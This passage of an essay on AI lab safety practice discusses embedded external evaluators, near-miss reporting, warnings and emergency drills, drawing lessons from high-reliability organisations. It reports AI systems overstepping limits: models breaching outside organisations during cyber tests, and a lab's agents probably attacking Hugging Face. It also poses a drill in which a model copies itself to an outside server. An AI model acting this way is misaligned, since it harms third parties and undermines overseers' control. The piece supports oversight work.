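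Evaluators with access to a company's systems could see things that no model test would reveal, such as a growing backlog of reviews or a safeguard that somebody has switched off. For example, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator who could look at the company's systems might have asked about the missing filters in the first month.

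The clearest result since the pledge is METR's eleven-week examination of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, which showed that an outside group could get enough access to dispute the company's own figure. OpenAI's main example, the review of its internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, appeared in October but came from a pilot earlier in the year, so it is not evidence that the company has acted on its pledge.

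Much of the arrangement is still unsettled. By 15 December Anthropic intends to publish a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Protecting their independence is difficult because, as Brundage argued when he left OpenAI, people who work beside a company's employees every day may come to share their view of it. Rotating the evaluators and letting an outside body choose them would help. So would barring companies from ending an evaluator's access because they disliked a finding, since evaluators who need an invitation have a reason to be careful about what they publish.

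Anthropic no longer lets management alone choose the external reviewers of its risk reports. Since April 2026, the choice has also needed approval from the company's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### A test from high-reliability organisations

Other industries have had to judge whether an organisation can handle dangerous work at speed. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had very few serious accidents despite constant hazards. They called these high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, described how even the lowest-ranking person on a carrier's deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flights if they saw a danger, without first asking a superior. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe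 later found that such organisations treat a near miss as a sign of weakness, while others might see it as proof that their defences worked.

The comparison is imperfect because a carrier's crew launches similar aircraft thousands of times, while a lab's newest model may behave in ways nobody has seen before. Some scholars also doubt that good organisation can prevent accidents in very complex systems. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documented a series of near disasters with US nuclear weapons and argued that an apparently excellent safety record was partly due to luck. Still, the research suggests asking whether a lab reports near misses, whether warnings reach somebody who can stop the work, and whether the lab rehearses emergencies.

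Labs have improved most at reporting near misses. According to Reuters, OpenAI promised in September 2026 to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and disclosed six cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's August report in full, credits the company with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst.

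Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, a third party that neither employs nor licenses them, in exchange for some protection from penalties. AI companies mostly decide for themselves which near misses to publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a near miss may not qualify because it caused no serious harm.

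The evidence on warnings is weaker. Researchers who run a training job can usually halt it, and under OpenAI's newer rules, staff are expected to pause a run when they can't quickly show that a serious alarm is false. These powers suit sudden events better than problems that build up slowly, such as reviewers falling further behind each month, because no one has a reason to halt a run on any particular day. Brundage's warnings about OpenAI's gaps reached the top of the company, its executives and board, but the public doesn't know what they did about them.

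It is also unclear whether anyone warned Anthropic before its models breached three outside organisations during cyber tests. In a follow-up letter, the office of Representative Casar listed this among the questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. Casar also asked which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there had been no other incidents. Knowing whether there was a warning would help show whether Anthropic needs to get better at noticing such risks or to make sure that someone has the authority to act on warnings.

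In its draft framework of December 2023, OpenAI recommended safety drills at least once a year so that staff would have practised responding to a fast-moving emergency. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised exercises for situations such as pausing training or responding to a theft of model weights. Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap has no separate goal for emergency exercises.

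Some of the labs' other work comes close to a drill. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report was a rehearsal of its written safety argument, which tested the company's reasoning. OpenAI tested its software by having teams of AI agents attack its research systems before it resumed training on 1 October. Neither exercise tested whether people would make the right decision under pressure, with incomplete information and a product launch at stake. OpenAI's real pauses gave its staff some practice at this, but a lab that relies on real emergencies for practice gets none before the first one.

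American nuclear plants follow stricter rules. They must hold a full emergency exercise at least every two years, and federal officials evaluate it. An equivalent exercise at a lab might begin with a false report that a model had copied itself to an outside server. Observers would time how long staff took to stop every running copy, and note who gave the order if the chief executive could not be reached. They would also check whether the monitoring still worked with the main systems switched off. OpenAI now aims to alert somebody within 30 minutes of a suspicious action. In July, before it set that target, it did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended.
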